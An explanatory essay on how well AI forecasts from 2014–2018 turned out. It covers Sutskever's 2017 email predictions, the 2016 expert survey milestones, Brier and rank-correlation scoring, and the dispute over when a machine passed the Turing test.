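# Scoring the AI Forecasts of 2014–2018: Which Capabilities and Risks Were Expected First, and Which Came

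## What AI could do in 2014–2018, and who was forecasting

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do things people use intelligence to do, such as recognising a face, translating a letter or playing chess. Between 2014 and 2018, many people tried to forecast where it was heading. Researchers answered surveys about when a machine would be able to fold laundry or write a school essay. Companies announced what they planned to build next. Economists estimated which occupations machines could take over. A smaller number of writers, including philosophers and security specialists, tried to work out what would go wrong.

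Many of the dates in those forecasts have now arrived. By December 2026, we can compare the order in which abilities and harms were expected with the order in which they came, and see which kinds of reasoning did well. A fair comparison has to consider what the forecasters knew at the time. ChatGPT did not exist. Computers were beating champions at the board game Go but struggled to keep up a two-minute chat about films.

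### One network for each task

People were extrapolating mostly from progress in neural networks. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, rather than on rules written by hand. The builders show the network an example, measure how wrong its output is, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error. After millions of rounds, the network may be good at the task.

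The idea of neural networks was decades old but had long been unfashionable. Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*) that neural networks were "a niche little subject on the side" when he started out. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won a photograph-labelling contest by a wide margin, and much of the field switched to neural networks.

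The gains that followed were large. According to the AI Index (2017), a collection of statistics about the field, the error rate of AI systems in labelling ImageNet photographs fell from 28% in 2010 to under 3% by 2016. People get about 5% wrong. The index also lists a 2017 system that learned from 129,450 clinical images and classified skin cancers about as well as the 21 dermatologists it was compared with. Also in 2017, Microsoft and IBM came close to human accuracy in transcribing a standard set of recorded telephone calls.

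Each of these was a separate system, though, and none could do another's job. The AI Index points out that a person who can read Chinese characters probably also understands spoken Chinese, knows something about Chinese culture and can recommend a restaurant. In 2017 each of those abilities required a different AI system, and a small change in the task could ruin a system's performance. In 2019, Alec Radford of OpenAI and his colleagues called the systems of the time "narrow experts rather than competent generalists".

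This probably shaped how people forecast. If translation, essay writing and programming each need their own network and labelled examples, it makes sense to ask about them separately and to expect them to arrive one at a time.

### Agents that learned from reward

In AI research, an agent is a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, in a game, on a computer or in the physical world. A person can supply the right answer for a single step such as labelling a photograph, but often nobody can say which actions in an agent's series were the good ones. Reinforcement learning (RL) therefore trains agents by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a number, called the reward, that measures how well it is doing, and training makes it favour the actions that tend to bring more reward.

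In December 2013, DeepMind, a London company that Google bought a few weeks later, published the result that drew attention to RL. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) connected a neural network to seven old Atari 2600 video games. At each step the network received the last four frames of the screen and picked a joystick move. The reward was the change in the score. From this the network learned to estimate the long-run reward for every possible move, with later points counting slightly less than sooner ones. In training it usually took the move with the highest estimate, but it made some moves at random (nearly all of them at the start, one in ten later on) so that it could discover new strategies.

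The network was not given the rules, but it outperformed an expert human player on three of the seven games. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, presents going directly from raw pixels to joystick actions as the network's major achievement, since earlier programs had relied on people to describe the important features of the screen.

By 2015 DeepMind had applied the method to 49 games and reached human level on most of them, according to the AI Index, though it remained far below that level on a few. One of these was the notoriously hard Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player must make a long series of correct moves before scoring. An agent that learns from the score has nothing to learn from until then. Mnih and colleagues had already noted the general problem that thousands of steps can separate an action from the reward it leads to.

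In March 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, and won four. Google wrote on its blog that the result had surprised everyone, including Google itself. In the same post, it said that it used neural networks for specific tasks such as image recognition and search ranking, but that a machine that could flexibly learn the full range of human intellectual work was still a long way off.

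AlphaGo had started from records of human games. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) trained its successor, AlphaZero, entirely by self-play, which means having an agent compete with copies of itself. The program began with random moves. Each game was scored +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusted the network to predict these scores better and to give more weight to the moves that its look-ahead search had preferred. The improved network played the next games. Within 24 hours the method had produced programs that beat the champion programs in chess, Go and shogi, the Japanese relative of chess.

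Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each of the three games, though people took the shared algorithm as a step towards a generalist system. The method also depended on conditions that are rare outside games: exact rules, an undisputed winner and the chance to play again as often as one likes. Training used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips solely to generate practice games.

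Even so, a lot of the period's excitement was about games. OpenAI, founded at the end of 2015, had game-playing among its goals for 2016. Karpathy recalls that for a few years "everyone was doing reinforcement learning on games". That is an exaggeration, since translation and speech recognition were also advancing, but it conveys what an ambitious young researcher would have been told to work on.

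### Weak conversation

Language looked much less promising, at least in conversation. In *A Neural Conversational Model*, Vinyals and Le (2015) trained a network on 62 million sentences from film subtitles to predict each line from the one before. It correctly answered that cats have four legs and that the sky is blue, but it also answered that a spider has three legs and that ten minus two is seventy-two. It said it was a lawyer when asked about its job, and a doctor when asked again in slightly different words.

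Vinyals and Le were still pleased with it, with some reason, because nobody had programmed in any facts or rules of grammar. A second version, trained on computer helpdesk records, successfully talked a user through a connection problem. But the researchers doubted that this approach alone could solve conversation, because people talk to exchange information and reach goals over many turns, while the network learned only to produce a likely next reply.

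Amazon set up a larger test in 2016, when it announced the Alexa Prize, a contest for university teams to build a program that could chat coherently and engagingly for 20 minutes with users of its voice assistant, Alexa. *Conversational AI* (Ram, Gabriel and colleagues, 2018) reports that by the end of the first year's semi-finals, the 15 competing programs had an average rating of 2.87 out of 5, and the median conversation lasted one minute and 35 seconds. Even for open-ended conversation, many teams built their programs from single-task modules, such as one for news, one for facts and one for the weather, with another component to choose among the replies.

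The finals went better, as expected, since the best programs were talking to a designated partner in front of judges. The 2017 winner scored 3.17, with conversations of about ten minutes. *Building A User-Centric and Content-Driven Socialbot* (2020) reports that the 2018 winner scored 3.1, with conversations of about the same length. The two scores are only loosely comparable because the panels differed and the 2017 winner did not compete again. Still, the two finals gave viewers little reason to expect a sudden jump.

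The AI Index said that chatbots fell far short of human dialogue, but it had no chart of their progress because the field had no widely accepted way to measure it. Many of the milestones it listed were in games, which are easy to score. Alan Mackworth, a computer scientist who contributed a comment to the report, warned that "the data that are easy to get may not be the most informative."

### Why the period ends in 2018

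A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text, and a large one is called a large language model, or LLM. Given the words "ten minus two is", it assigns a probability to every possible continuation, and training raises the probability of whatever came next in the source. A network that predicts well across enough different text has to learn a good deal, including, in this example, some arithmetic.

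Language models also have a practical advantage over RL agents. A language model gets a correction at every word during training, and people have already written the text, whereas an RL agent may have to act for a long time before it receives any reward.

In June 2018 OpenAI published the first model in the GPT series. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues trained a network to predict the text of more than 7,000 unpublished books. This long first stage, in which a model learns to predict a large body of data, is called pretraining. They then trained the same network fairly briefly on labelled examples for each of a range of tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another or answering questions from school exams. It set new records on 9 of 12 tasks, against rivals that included systems built specifically for each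 task. When choosing the right ending for a short story from two options, it was correct 86.5% of the time, up from the previous best of 77.6%.

Forecasts from before mid-2018 form a natural group because the forecasters had not seen one pretrained network do well at a range of language tasks. The boundary is a little blurred. Radford and colleagues cite earlier researchers who had pretrained networks on text and then adapted them, so a close reader of the technical literature could have had the idea sooner. The first GPT also was not a generalist in the later sense, since it still needed separate tuning for every task.

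Forecasters working after February 2019 had different evidence, because that month OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* introduced GPT-2, "a direct scale-up of GPT" with more than ten times the parameters and more than ten times the data. GPT-2 could attempt translation and summarising without training for either, though its scores were well below the best. It could also write a page of coherent prose, but occasionally made mistakes such as describing fires burning under water.

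### The forecasters

Five groups left expectations definite enough to compare with events.

- Surveyed researchers gave dates or probabilities for particular abilities, above all the 352 machine learning authors who answered Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, in May and June 2016.
- Laboratories, chiefly DeepMind and OpenAI, revealed what they expected through the goals they announced and the projects they chose to staff.
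- AI safety writers, among them the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, asked how AI systems might cause harm that nobody intended.
- Security analysts looked at misuse, the harm that criminals, governments and propagandists might do with AI on purpose.
- Labour economists estimated which occupations machines could take over and how many workers held them.

An earlier poll suggests that experts had not settled on a technical route to human-level AI just before the period began. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed several groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 and got 170 responses. They asked which research approaches might contribute most to a machine that could do most human jobs as well as a typical person, and respondents could choose as many as they liked. Cognitive science was chosen most often, by 48%.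 Artificial neural networks got 40%, large-scale datasets 36% and robotics 4%. The list did not include reinforcement learning or language modelling, though respondents who favoured either could have chosen neural networks.

### What followed

- May 2020: OpenAI described GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020).
- 30 November 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large language model, the date History.com gives in *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (2025).
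- September 2024: OpenAI released o1, a "reasoning model", meaning a language model that has learned through RL to work through a problem at length before it answers.
- 2025: Software agents built on language models came into everyday use among programmers; Karpathy told Patel that he used Claude and Codex daily.
- May 2026: An internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture in geometry, as The Decoder reported that month.

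## How to turn an old statement into something that can be scored

Few people who wrote about AI between 2014 and 2018 worded their statements so that they could be scored later. They said that something "should" happen in a few years, or that it might go badly wrong, or that their laboratory was working on it. Before comparing such a statement with events, a scorer has to decide whether it belongs in the sample, what it claims, and by when. These decisions can affect the score more than the arithmetic does. One email from July 2017 gets either −0.5 or a perfect 1 for the order it predicted, depending on what counts as passing the Turing test.

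### Choosing the statements

Choosing forecasts from famous quotations creates selection bias, because how a forecast turned out affects whether people remember it. People repeat wildly wrong predictions for years, and forecasters who were right have reason to mention it again. People rarely repeat a forecast that was only a little early. A sample of famous quotations will therefore contain mostly forecasts that were right or badly wrong, and very few in between.

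A scorer can prevent cherry-picking by choosing a source before checking any outcomes, then scoring everything in it that qualifies. Levermore (2023) did this with all 32 questions about narrow tasks in the 2016 survey of machine learning researchers, including dull tasks such as sorting very long lists. The method isn't perfect, because someone had already chosen which questions to put in the survey.

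Sorting statements by kind also helps. A forecast is a claim that something will happen, usually by some date. A warning is a claim that something could happen, often if nobody acts, so if the harm never came, people may have acted on the warning. A research agenda lists problems that its writers think are worth working on, and may imply nothing about timing. A fundraising pitch can contain real forecasts, but its writer has a reason to make advances sound close.

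It seems better to score warnings by a less demanding standard than to leave them out. Keeping only the clean forecasts would avoid a lot of argument, but it would exclude much of what safety writers and security analysts produced, which was mostly warnings. A scorer can check whether the harm occurred, and whether it occurred before other harms on the same list, without holding the writer to a date they never gave.

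### Deciding what a statement claims

A sentence that joins four predictions with "and" is false if any one of them fails. Scoring it whole is faithful to what the forecaster wrote, but long sentences will then nearly always be scored as false. Splitting it into four claims gives more information, but the four are not independent evidence. A forecaster who is too optimistic about computer hardware, for example, may get all four wrong for that one reason.

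Each claim then needs a deadline. "Within three years" runs from the date of writing. A claim with no date can still count towards a predicted order. Under a strict deadline, a near miss scores the same as a hopeless one. On 12 June 2017 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who led its research, promised in an update to colleagues that OpenAI would "solve" the one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2 in a month. *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024) includes the update. OpenAI's program beat the world's best one-on-one players on 11 August, a month late. A strict scorer marks this as a miss, though most people would call it a good forecast. So it helps to record when the capability arrived as well as whether the forecast met its deadline.

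Another choice is between "feasible" and "in use". In the 2016 survey, a task was feasible if a top laboratory could do it within a year if it chose to try. This wording is useful because a laboratory may be able to build a champion Angry Birds player but not care to. But outsiders can't easily observe what a laboratory could do. Levermore counted only public achievements, and allowed for the extra year by checking, six and a half years after the survey, which tasks had been done of those the researchers had expected to be feasible within five and a half. He acknowledged that this probably undercounts, because plenty of feasible tasks are never done.

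For harms and jobs, "in use" is usually the better test, because a fraud harms no one until someone commits it. The wording of the forecast often determines which test to use. For example, a prediction that AI would win contests is correct only if AI has won some.

Hindsight can also make an old phrase seem to have meant exactly what later happened. After ChatGPT, it is hard to read "convincing chatbot" as a reader in 2017 would have. The best protection is to write down what would count as the forecast coming true, using only material from the time, before looking up the result. Ideally, a different person looks it up. This protection is limited, because nobody in December 2026 can forget ChatGPT.

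Two further rules help with vague wording. The first is to reject any reading on which the event had already happened when the forecaster wrote, because a forecast is about the future. The second is to score both readings when two sensible ones remain, and to give both results. Even a careful judge will be unsure. Levermore decided that 10 of the 32 milestones had happened, but gave a 90% range of 7 to 15, and judges of the same survey disagree about particular milestones.

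### Scoring probabilities

The Brier score suits forecasts that come with probabilities. Take the stated probability, p, and subtract the outcome, o, which is 1 if the event happened by the deadline and 0 if it didn't. Square the result, and average over all N forecasts:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Each forecast is scored by squaring the difference between the probability given and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. Someone who gave an event an 80% chance gets 0.04 if it happened and 0.64 if it didn't. Squaring penalizes confident errors heavily. Perfect foresight gives 0, always answering 50% gives 0.25, and picking probabilities at random gives about 0.33 on average.

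These reference points show only whether a forecaster did better than an uninformed guess. Levermore also recalculated the experts' score after moving all their forecasts later or earlier by the same factor, and again after shuffling the forecasts among the milestones. The shuffled version is more relevant to the question of order, because if it had scored as well as the real one, the experts would have shown no knowledge of which abilities were closer.

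Getting a probability out of an old forecast can take judgement. Suppose a researcher gave a task a 10% chance within 3 years and a 50% chance within 10, and we want the chance at 5.5 years. Levermore rounded down to 10%. A straight line between the two points gives about 24%. Rounding down worsens the score from 0.58 to 0.81 if the task was done in time, but improves it from 0.06 to 0.01 if it wasn't. Levermore thought that rounding down treated the experts unfairly, but it does so only for events that happened.

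The form of the question matters too. The surveyed researchers gave a median of 40 years when asked when there would be a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, but a median probability of only 30% when asked how likely it was in 40 years. Levermore checked ten of the narrower questions and found that asking for a probability produced later forecasts in five, earlier ones in two and the same forecasts in three. Mixing the two kinds of answer in one score would be a mistake.

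If the deadline has passed and the event has not happened, the outcome is 0, even if the event looks close. A forecast whose deadline is still ahead should stay out of the score, even if the event has already happened. Counting events that came early while leaving out those still pending would make bold forecasters look better than they were.

### Scoring an order

Many old statements give no probabilities but do imply that one thing would come before another. For these, Kendall's rank correlation works on pairs of events. A pair agrees if its two events came in the predicted order, and disagrees if they came in the opposite order:

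rank correlation = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all decided pairs

The result runs from −1 for a completely reversed order to 1 for a perfect one. A value of 0 means that as many pairs disagreed as agreed. Kendall's basic formula divides by the number of all pairs, including ties. A variant divides only by the number of decided pairs, which suits forecasts where some of the events have not happened yet.

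Suppose someone predicted the order A, B, C, D. B came in 2018, A in 2020 and C in 2024, and D has not come. This gives six pairs, including those with D, because we know that A, B and C came before it. Five pairs are in the predicted order and one, A and B, is reversed, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. If C had not come either, we would not know whether C or D would be first, so that pair would drop out and the score would be (4 − 1)/5, or 0.6. Pairs with the same forecast date or the same arrival date also drop out.

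This makes order more forgiving than dates. A forecaster who expected everything ten years too soon can still get 1.

### Sutskever's email of 12 July 2017

A month after the Dota promise, Sutskever wrote to Elon Musk, who was then OpenAI's co-chair, and Greg Brockman, another co-founder. He predicted that within three years robotics would be "completely solved", AI would solve a long-standing unproven theorem, AIs would consistently win programming competitions, and there would be convincing chatbots, "though no one should pass the Turing test".

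That makes five claims with a deadline of 12 July 2020. Sutskever also wrote in the email that in as little as four years there would be "an actual chance" that, given the right algorithm, an overnight experiment would produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. This claim can't be scored, because no outcome could show that there had been no chance.

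| Claim | True by 12 July 2020? | Arrival, as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Robotics "completely solved" | No | Not yet |
| AI solves a long-standing unproven theorem | No | May 2026 at the latest |
| AIs consistently win programming contests | No | July–August 2026 |
| Convincing chatbots | Arguable | Between 2020 and late 2022 |
| Nobody passes the Turing test | Yes | A model passed by March 2025, on a 2017 standard |

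Robotics is the easiest to resolve. Levermore judged that in February 2023 there was still no robot that could fold laundry or assemble LEGO as the survey required. "Completely" is such a strong word that robots in December 2026 don't come close to satisfying it either.

When Sutskever's theorem prediction came true depends on what counts as AI. In 1996 a conventional search program proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra from the 1930s. Counting that would mean the prediction came true two decades before he made it, so he presumably meant a system that learns. On that reading, the best-known early case is the unit distance conjecture, which an OpenAI model disproved in May 2026. Excluding disproofs could move the date by only a few months, since The Information's *How OpenAI Beat Math* reports that OpenAI released 722 papers with AI-created solutions to mathematical problems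 that October. A system that learns may have proved a less famous theorem earlier.

We can trace AI's progress in programming through contest results. At the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school pupils, OpenAI's system placed near the middle of the field. In 2025 it would have come sixth of about 330, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). In September 2025 it solved all 12 problems at the world finals of the ICPC, the main university contest. Willison (2025) quotes an OpenAI researcher as saying that the best human team solved 11, and Google DeepMind (2025) reported that its Gemini solved 10.

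However, one win is not enough to satisfy "consistently". Earlier that summer a human programmer, Przemysław Dębiak, had beaten OpenAI's model in one division of the finals run by AtCoder, a Japanese contest organiser. In *LiveCodeBench Pro*, Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) worked with olympiad medallists to re-examine reports that language models outperformed elite programmers and to look for remaining limitations.

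The results from the summer of 2026 were clearer. In July OpenAI won both divisions at AtCoder, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). In the algorithm division it solved two problems that none of the 12 human finalists solved. In August another developer's system scored 535.4 out of 600 on the new IOI problems, under the contestants' time limits, against 498.27 for the best human. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ginsburg (2026) believes this was the first time an AI had outscored every contestant on an IOI problem set. These were exhibitions or parallel runs, so no AI won an official title, but I doubt that Sutskever meant to require one.

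Chatbots are the arguable case. OpenAI had described GPT-3 six weeks before the deadline, and it could hold a plausible conversation for a while. A scorer who requires a finished product that ordinary people found convincing would instead choose ChatGPT, which was released in November 2022, after the deadline.

Sutskever gave no probabilities, so we can't calculate an exact Brier score, but we can calculate scores for assumed probabilities. If "should" means 80% for all five claims, he gets 0.40 if the chatbot claim counts as correct and 0.52 if it doesn't. If "should" means 60%, he gets 0.28 or 0.32. Because at most two of the five claims were correct, assigning them all the same probability above 50% gives a worse score than the 0.25 he would have earned by assigning 50% to each.

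### When did a machine pass the Turing test?

Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. The date a machine passed affects every order pair in the email.

No machine had passed by July 2020. The Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest that ran from 1991 to 2019, offered a silver medal for fooling half the judges in this three-party format. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) reports that no chatbot ever met that standard. A chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, achieved one disputed pass in 2014. The organisers of the 2014 test relied on Turing's guess that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. Temtsin and colleagues object that this was a prediction, not a pass mark.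 Sutskever evidently didn't accept the Goostman result either, since it came before the email.

The strongest claim to a first pass dates from March 2025. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had interrogators chat with a human and an AI system at the same time for five minutes. The interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, well over the Loebner threshold, when it was instructed to play an introverted young person who used slang. Without those instructions the figure fell to 36%, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. Still, chatbot builders had always written characters for their programs, and a rule drawn up in 2017 would probably not have forbidden it.

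Five minutes is a short time for two conversations. *AI passed the Turing test. The unsettling part is how* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that in a later version with 15-minute games, interrogators chose GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a Finnish test in which judges were right in 17 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3. That met the criterion fixed in advance, but with only 36 games, the result is also compatible, by my calculation, with judges who are right about twice as often as they are wrong.

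Temtsin and colleagues deny that any model has passed the Turing test, because no earlier experiment followed Turing's instructions. Turing set no time limit, and he compared the machine with a man pretending to be a woman. The machine succeeds if interrogators are wrong as often when it plays as when the man does. When Temtsin and colleagues ran the game without a time limit, only one participant in 37 games mistook the language model for the human.

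This is a serious result, but it tested GPT-4-Turbo, an older model than GPT-4.5. The paper also describes a separate experiment with seven-minute games, in which interrogators caught ChatGPT-4 nine times out of ten, so the older models may have been easy to spot with or without a time limit. Nobody seems to have tested a stronger model playing a character with unlimited time. To score a statement from 2017, I would use the Loebner standard, since it existed then, and date the pass to March 2025.

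### The order implied by the email

Sutskever expected AI to have four abilities by July 2020 but not to have passed the Turing test. This implies four pairs, each with one ability coming before a Turing test pass. He didn't rank the four abilities against each other.

If the pass is dated to March 2025, only convincing chatbots came in the predicted order. Consistent contest wins came in 2026, and even the single ICPC victory was six months too late. The theorem also came after the pass, unless someone finds an earlier case, and robotics has not arrived. The score is (1 − 3)/4, or −0.5. Requiring 15-minute games probably wouldn't change the score, because the journal published that experiment in May 2026 and the games must have taken place earlier.

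Under Temtsin and colleagues' standard, the Turing test has not yet been passed. The chatbot, contest and theorem pairs then all agree with the prediction, the robotics pair is undecided, and the score is (3 − 0)/3, which is 1. The four pairs are not independent evidence, because they all share the Turing test and changing its date flips most of them together. I think −0.5 is the fairer figure, though I wouldn't rely on it much.

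### What a private pitch can show

The July email ends with a promise on a much shorter timescale, about adversarial examples. These are inputs, such as photographs, that someone has altered slightly so that a neural network gets them wrong, even though a person may see no difference. Sutskever reported that OpenAI's defence was starting to work on the ImageNet photographs, and wrote, "We will completely solve the problem of adversarial examples by the end of August." OpenAI didn't solve it in the seven weeks that left, and it was still an open research problem years later.

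Readers may understandably discount all this as salesmanship. Musk had offered in 2015 to cover whatever OpenAI's other donors did not, according to the messages collected in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Immediately after the three-year predictions, Sutskever listed what OpenAI needed, including an increase from 600 to 5,000 GPUs, the chips used for training, at a cost of up to $12 million. He had told Musk in February 2016 that large clusters of computers mattered less than key ideas, but now he argued that with enough hardware the right algorithms would follow. The Dota work may have changed his mind, or he may have changed his argument to support the request.

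The adversarial examples promise makes me doubt that it was only salesmanship. Musk could check that promise by September, whereas a funder can't check a three-year prediction until the money is spent. Someone consciously exaggerating would have had good reason to leave the promise out. More likely Sutskever believed it, which suggests that a leading researcher could badly misjudge a problem his own team was working on that week.

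A pitch probably distorts dates more than order, because people asking for money have a reason to make everything seem closer. It can still favour the projects that the money would fund. The June update had called self-play a key path to AGI and promised a one-handed Rubik's Cube solve or a similar feat within six months. OpenAI was training a robot hand at the time, so it is unsurprising that robotics is among the things it expected to see solved.

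We can't infer from the email what the field as a whole believed. OpenAI released it during a legal dispute to support its account of why it had needed so much money, so it at least wasn't selected for bad forecasts. But the text immediately after the August promise is redacted, so any other predictions Sutskever made there are missing from the score.

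## Scoring the predicted order of 32 milestones

The 2016 survey of machine learning researchers is the fullest set of forecasts from the period. It gives dates and probabilities for 32 tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller, so it is the best available test of whether people in the field knew what would come first. Two people scored the forecasts in 2023 and were impressed. As of December 2026, the forecasts look a good deal worse, largely because AI began doing research mathematics before anyone had shown it beating the best human players at Angry Birds.

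### What the researchers answered

Grace and colleagues wrote to 1,634 authors from the 2015 meetings of two leading machine learning conferences, NIPS and ICML, and 21% replied. Their forecasts for human-level AI depended heavily on the wording of the question. Some were asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their average forecast reached a 50% chance in 45 years. Others were asked when machines could take over every occupation, and their forecast reached 50% in 122 years. The later date for occupations makes little sense, because machines that can do every task can also do every job.

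Each forecast also came from far fewer people than the survey's total of 352 researchers. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), the fuller write-up by the research group that ran the survey, explains that each person saw only four of the 32 tasks, picked at random. Between 24 and 52 people gave a forecast for any one task. About half of them estimated how many years it would be until the task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The rest estimated the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years.

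The two questions should have produced similar forecasts, but often they didn't. For writing a high-school history essay that would get high grades, the median answer to the "when" question was even odds in 7 years, or by 2023. People who got the "how likely" question gave a median chance of 25% within 10 years and 50% within 20, which puts even odds in 2036. Only 42 people considered the essay, so each date is based on about 20 people's answers.

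The same problem affects the whole list. By the medians of the "when" answers, 28 of the 32 tasks had at least a 50% chance of being achieved within ten years. Grace and colleagues reported 20 such tasks. They fitted a smooth probability curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves from both questions, and found the year in which the average reached 50%.

Most of the gap comes from including the "how likely" answers, which were more cautious. On those answers alone, only 16 tasks had a median chance of 50% or more within ten years. Eight tasks account for the difference between 28 and 20. Seven of them had a "when" median of exactly ten years, so a slightly later estimate was enough to exclude them. The eighth, beating the best Go players after practising on no more games than those players had, moved from 8.5 years to 17.6 because the "how likely" group gave it only a 10% chance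 within a decade.

Two of the eight, making a video of a scene from a new angle and imitating a particular singer, had "how likely" medians of 50% and 60%, so averaging the curves must have caused their delay. So none of the three totals is the researchers' real opinion. A scorer has to pick one set of answers, and both people who scored the survey in 2023 picked the "when" medians.

### The two scorings of 2023

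Patrick Levermore judged that AI had done 10 of the 32 tasks by February 2023, while the forecasts implied about 9. Levermore's *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (2023) first gave the forecasts a Brier score of 0.19, which he later revised to 0.21. On the revised figures, making every forecast 1.5 times later would have worsened the score to about 0.27, and making them 1.5 times sooner, to 0.29. Shuffling the forecasts among the tasks gave 0.31. He cautiously concluded from this that the experts had some idea of which areas would progress fastest.

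That conclusion is weaker than it looks because the 0.31 came from a single, unlucky random shuffle. The average over all possible shuffles of the same forecasts is 0.27, and about one shuffle in nine does at least as well as the researchers did.

The researchers expected 9 of the 32 tasks, or 28%. Someone with no opinion about individual tasks, who gave each one a 28% chance, would have scored 0.22, almost the same as the researchers' 0.21. Levermore's rounding down doesn't explain the similarity, since drawing straight lines between the forecast points also gives 0.22. The researchers did well in 2023 because they expected about the right number of tasks, and their opinions about individual tasks added almost nothing to the score.

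Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, used a simpler method. He compared the median date for each task with the year in which AI first did it, and found that the experts had been too early on six tasks and too late on six. He called their accuracy "mind-boggling" and singled out the school essay, which he thought AI had managed in 2023, the year the panel had predicted. He credited this forecast to all 352 experts, but it was the median of about 20 of them, and a similar number of their colleagues had forecast 2036.

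The timing of his tally was also a problem. All six tasks that came early had a forecast date of 2026, as did nine others that hadn't arrived by 2023. He could already count the six as evidence that the forecasters were too pessimistic, but none of the nine could be counted as late, and so as evidence of too much optimism, for another three years.

Levermore and Alexander gave the same verdict on every task except the essay, 31 of the 32. Levermore thanks Alexander for comments on a draft, so their verdicts weren't fully independent. In the comments under his post, Levermore said that he had looked for an essay written wholly by ChatGPT that had earned high marks and couldn't find one. One history teacher had rated two ChatGPT essays below average. Levermore then asked ChatGPT for an essay on whaling and the industrial revolution, the survey's own example, and a friend who taught history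 gave it 5 out of 9, a strong pass but not a high mark.

Levermore later wrote that he thought GPT-4 met the standard, though he hadn't looked closely and did not change his scoring. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so Alexander's date seems right. In the revised table, counting the essay as done would worsen the researchers' Brier score from 0.21 to 0.24. It is a bit alarming that one essay's grade can close most of the gap between a respectable score and the 0.25 that anyone gets by always saying 50%.

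### The repeats, and Platt's law

Alexander wrote that he would have been in awe of the experts "if not for the second survey." In the summer of 2022, Grace's team asked a new group of researchers about the 32 tasks. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) describes this survey as a rerun with almost all the questions unchanged. The team kept the tasks that AI had already done.

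Strangely, researchers in 2022 predicted future dates for some milestones that AI seemed to have already met. The program Pluribus beat top professionals at poker in 2019, and all three judges Alexander relied on agreed that this met the poker milestone, but the median researcher in 2022 expected it in 2027. By Alexander's dates, AI had also written simple Python programs and grouped pictures of unfamiliar objects by 2021, but the 2022 researchers expected both in 2025.

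Perhaps the respondents assumed that nobody would ask about something already done, and so read the tasks as harder than they were. Alexander could check this using five more milestones that his judges ruled ChatGPT had met. ChatGPT came out less than four months after the survey closed, so these tasks had not yet been done when the researchers answered. Their median forecasts for the five were 4, 5, 5, 9 and 10 years. Across the list, Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between how soon the 2022 researchers expected a task to be done and whether AI had done it.

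Alexander's explanation starts from Platt's law, the writer Charles Platt's observation that forecasts of transformative AI always put it about 30 years away. That is near enough to interest an audience but too far off for anyone to ask for details. Alexander suggests that people date smaller tasks in a similar way. They pick a number of years that sounds right for something easy, fairly hard or very hard, and they give the same number whenever they are asked. If "fairly hard" means six years, a person asked in 2016 will say 2022 and a person asked in 2022 will say 2028. If the task is then achieved in 2023, the first person will seem to have predicted it very well.

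To test this, he measured how far each date had moved between the surveys, which were six years apart. The median shift was three years. It would have been zero if people had a fixed view of the future and named the same calendar year both times, and six if they had followed Platt's law.

The 2016 answers contain further evidence for his explanation. For 13 of the 32 tasks, the median "when" answers for the three levels of probability were either 5, 10 and 15 years or 5, 10 and 20 years. All three medians were the same for transcribing accented speech in a noisy room as for a two-legged robot outrunning the world's best runners over 5 kilometres. Respondents seem to have had no particular view about either task, beyond a sense that both were hard but possible.

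Platt's law doesn't explain everything, though. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecasts for the three most distant tasks came closer by 29 years for publishable theorems, 24 for the Putnam mathematics contest and 14 for a bestselling novel. Researchers had plainly noticed some change in AI by 2019, when Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 296 of them for *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a few months after the release of GPT-2. The forecasts were earlier than in 2016 for 13 of the 18 tasks compared, even though the question was stricter. It was about when someone would achieve the task and make it public, whereas the 2016 researchers only had to say when it would be feasible.

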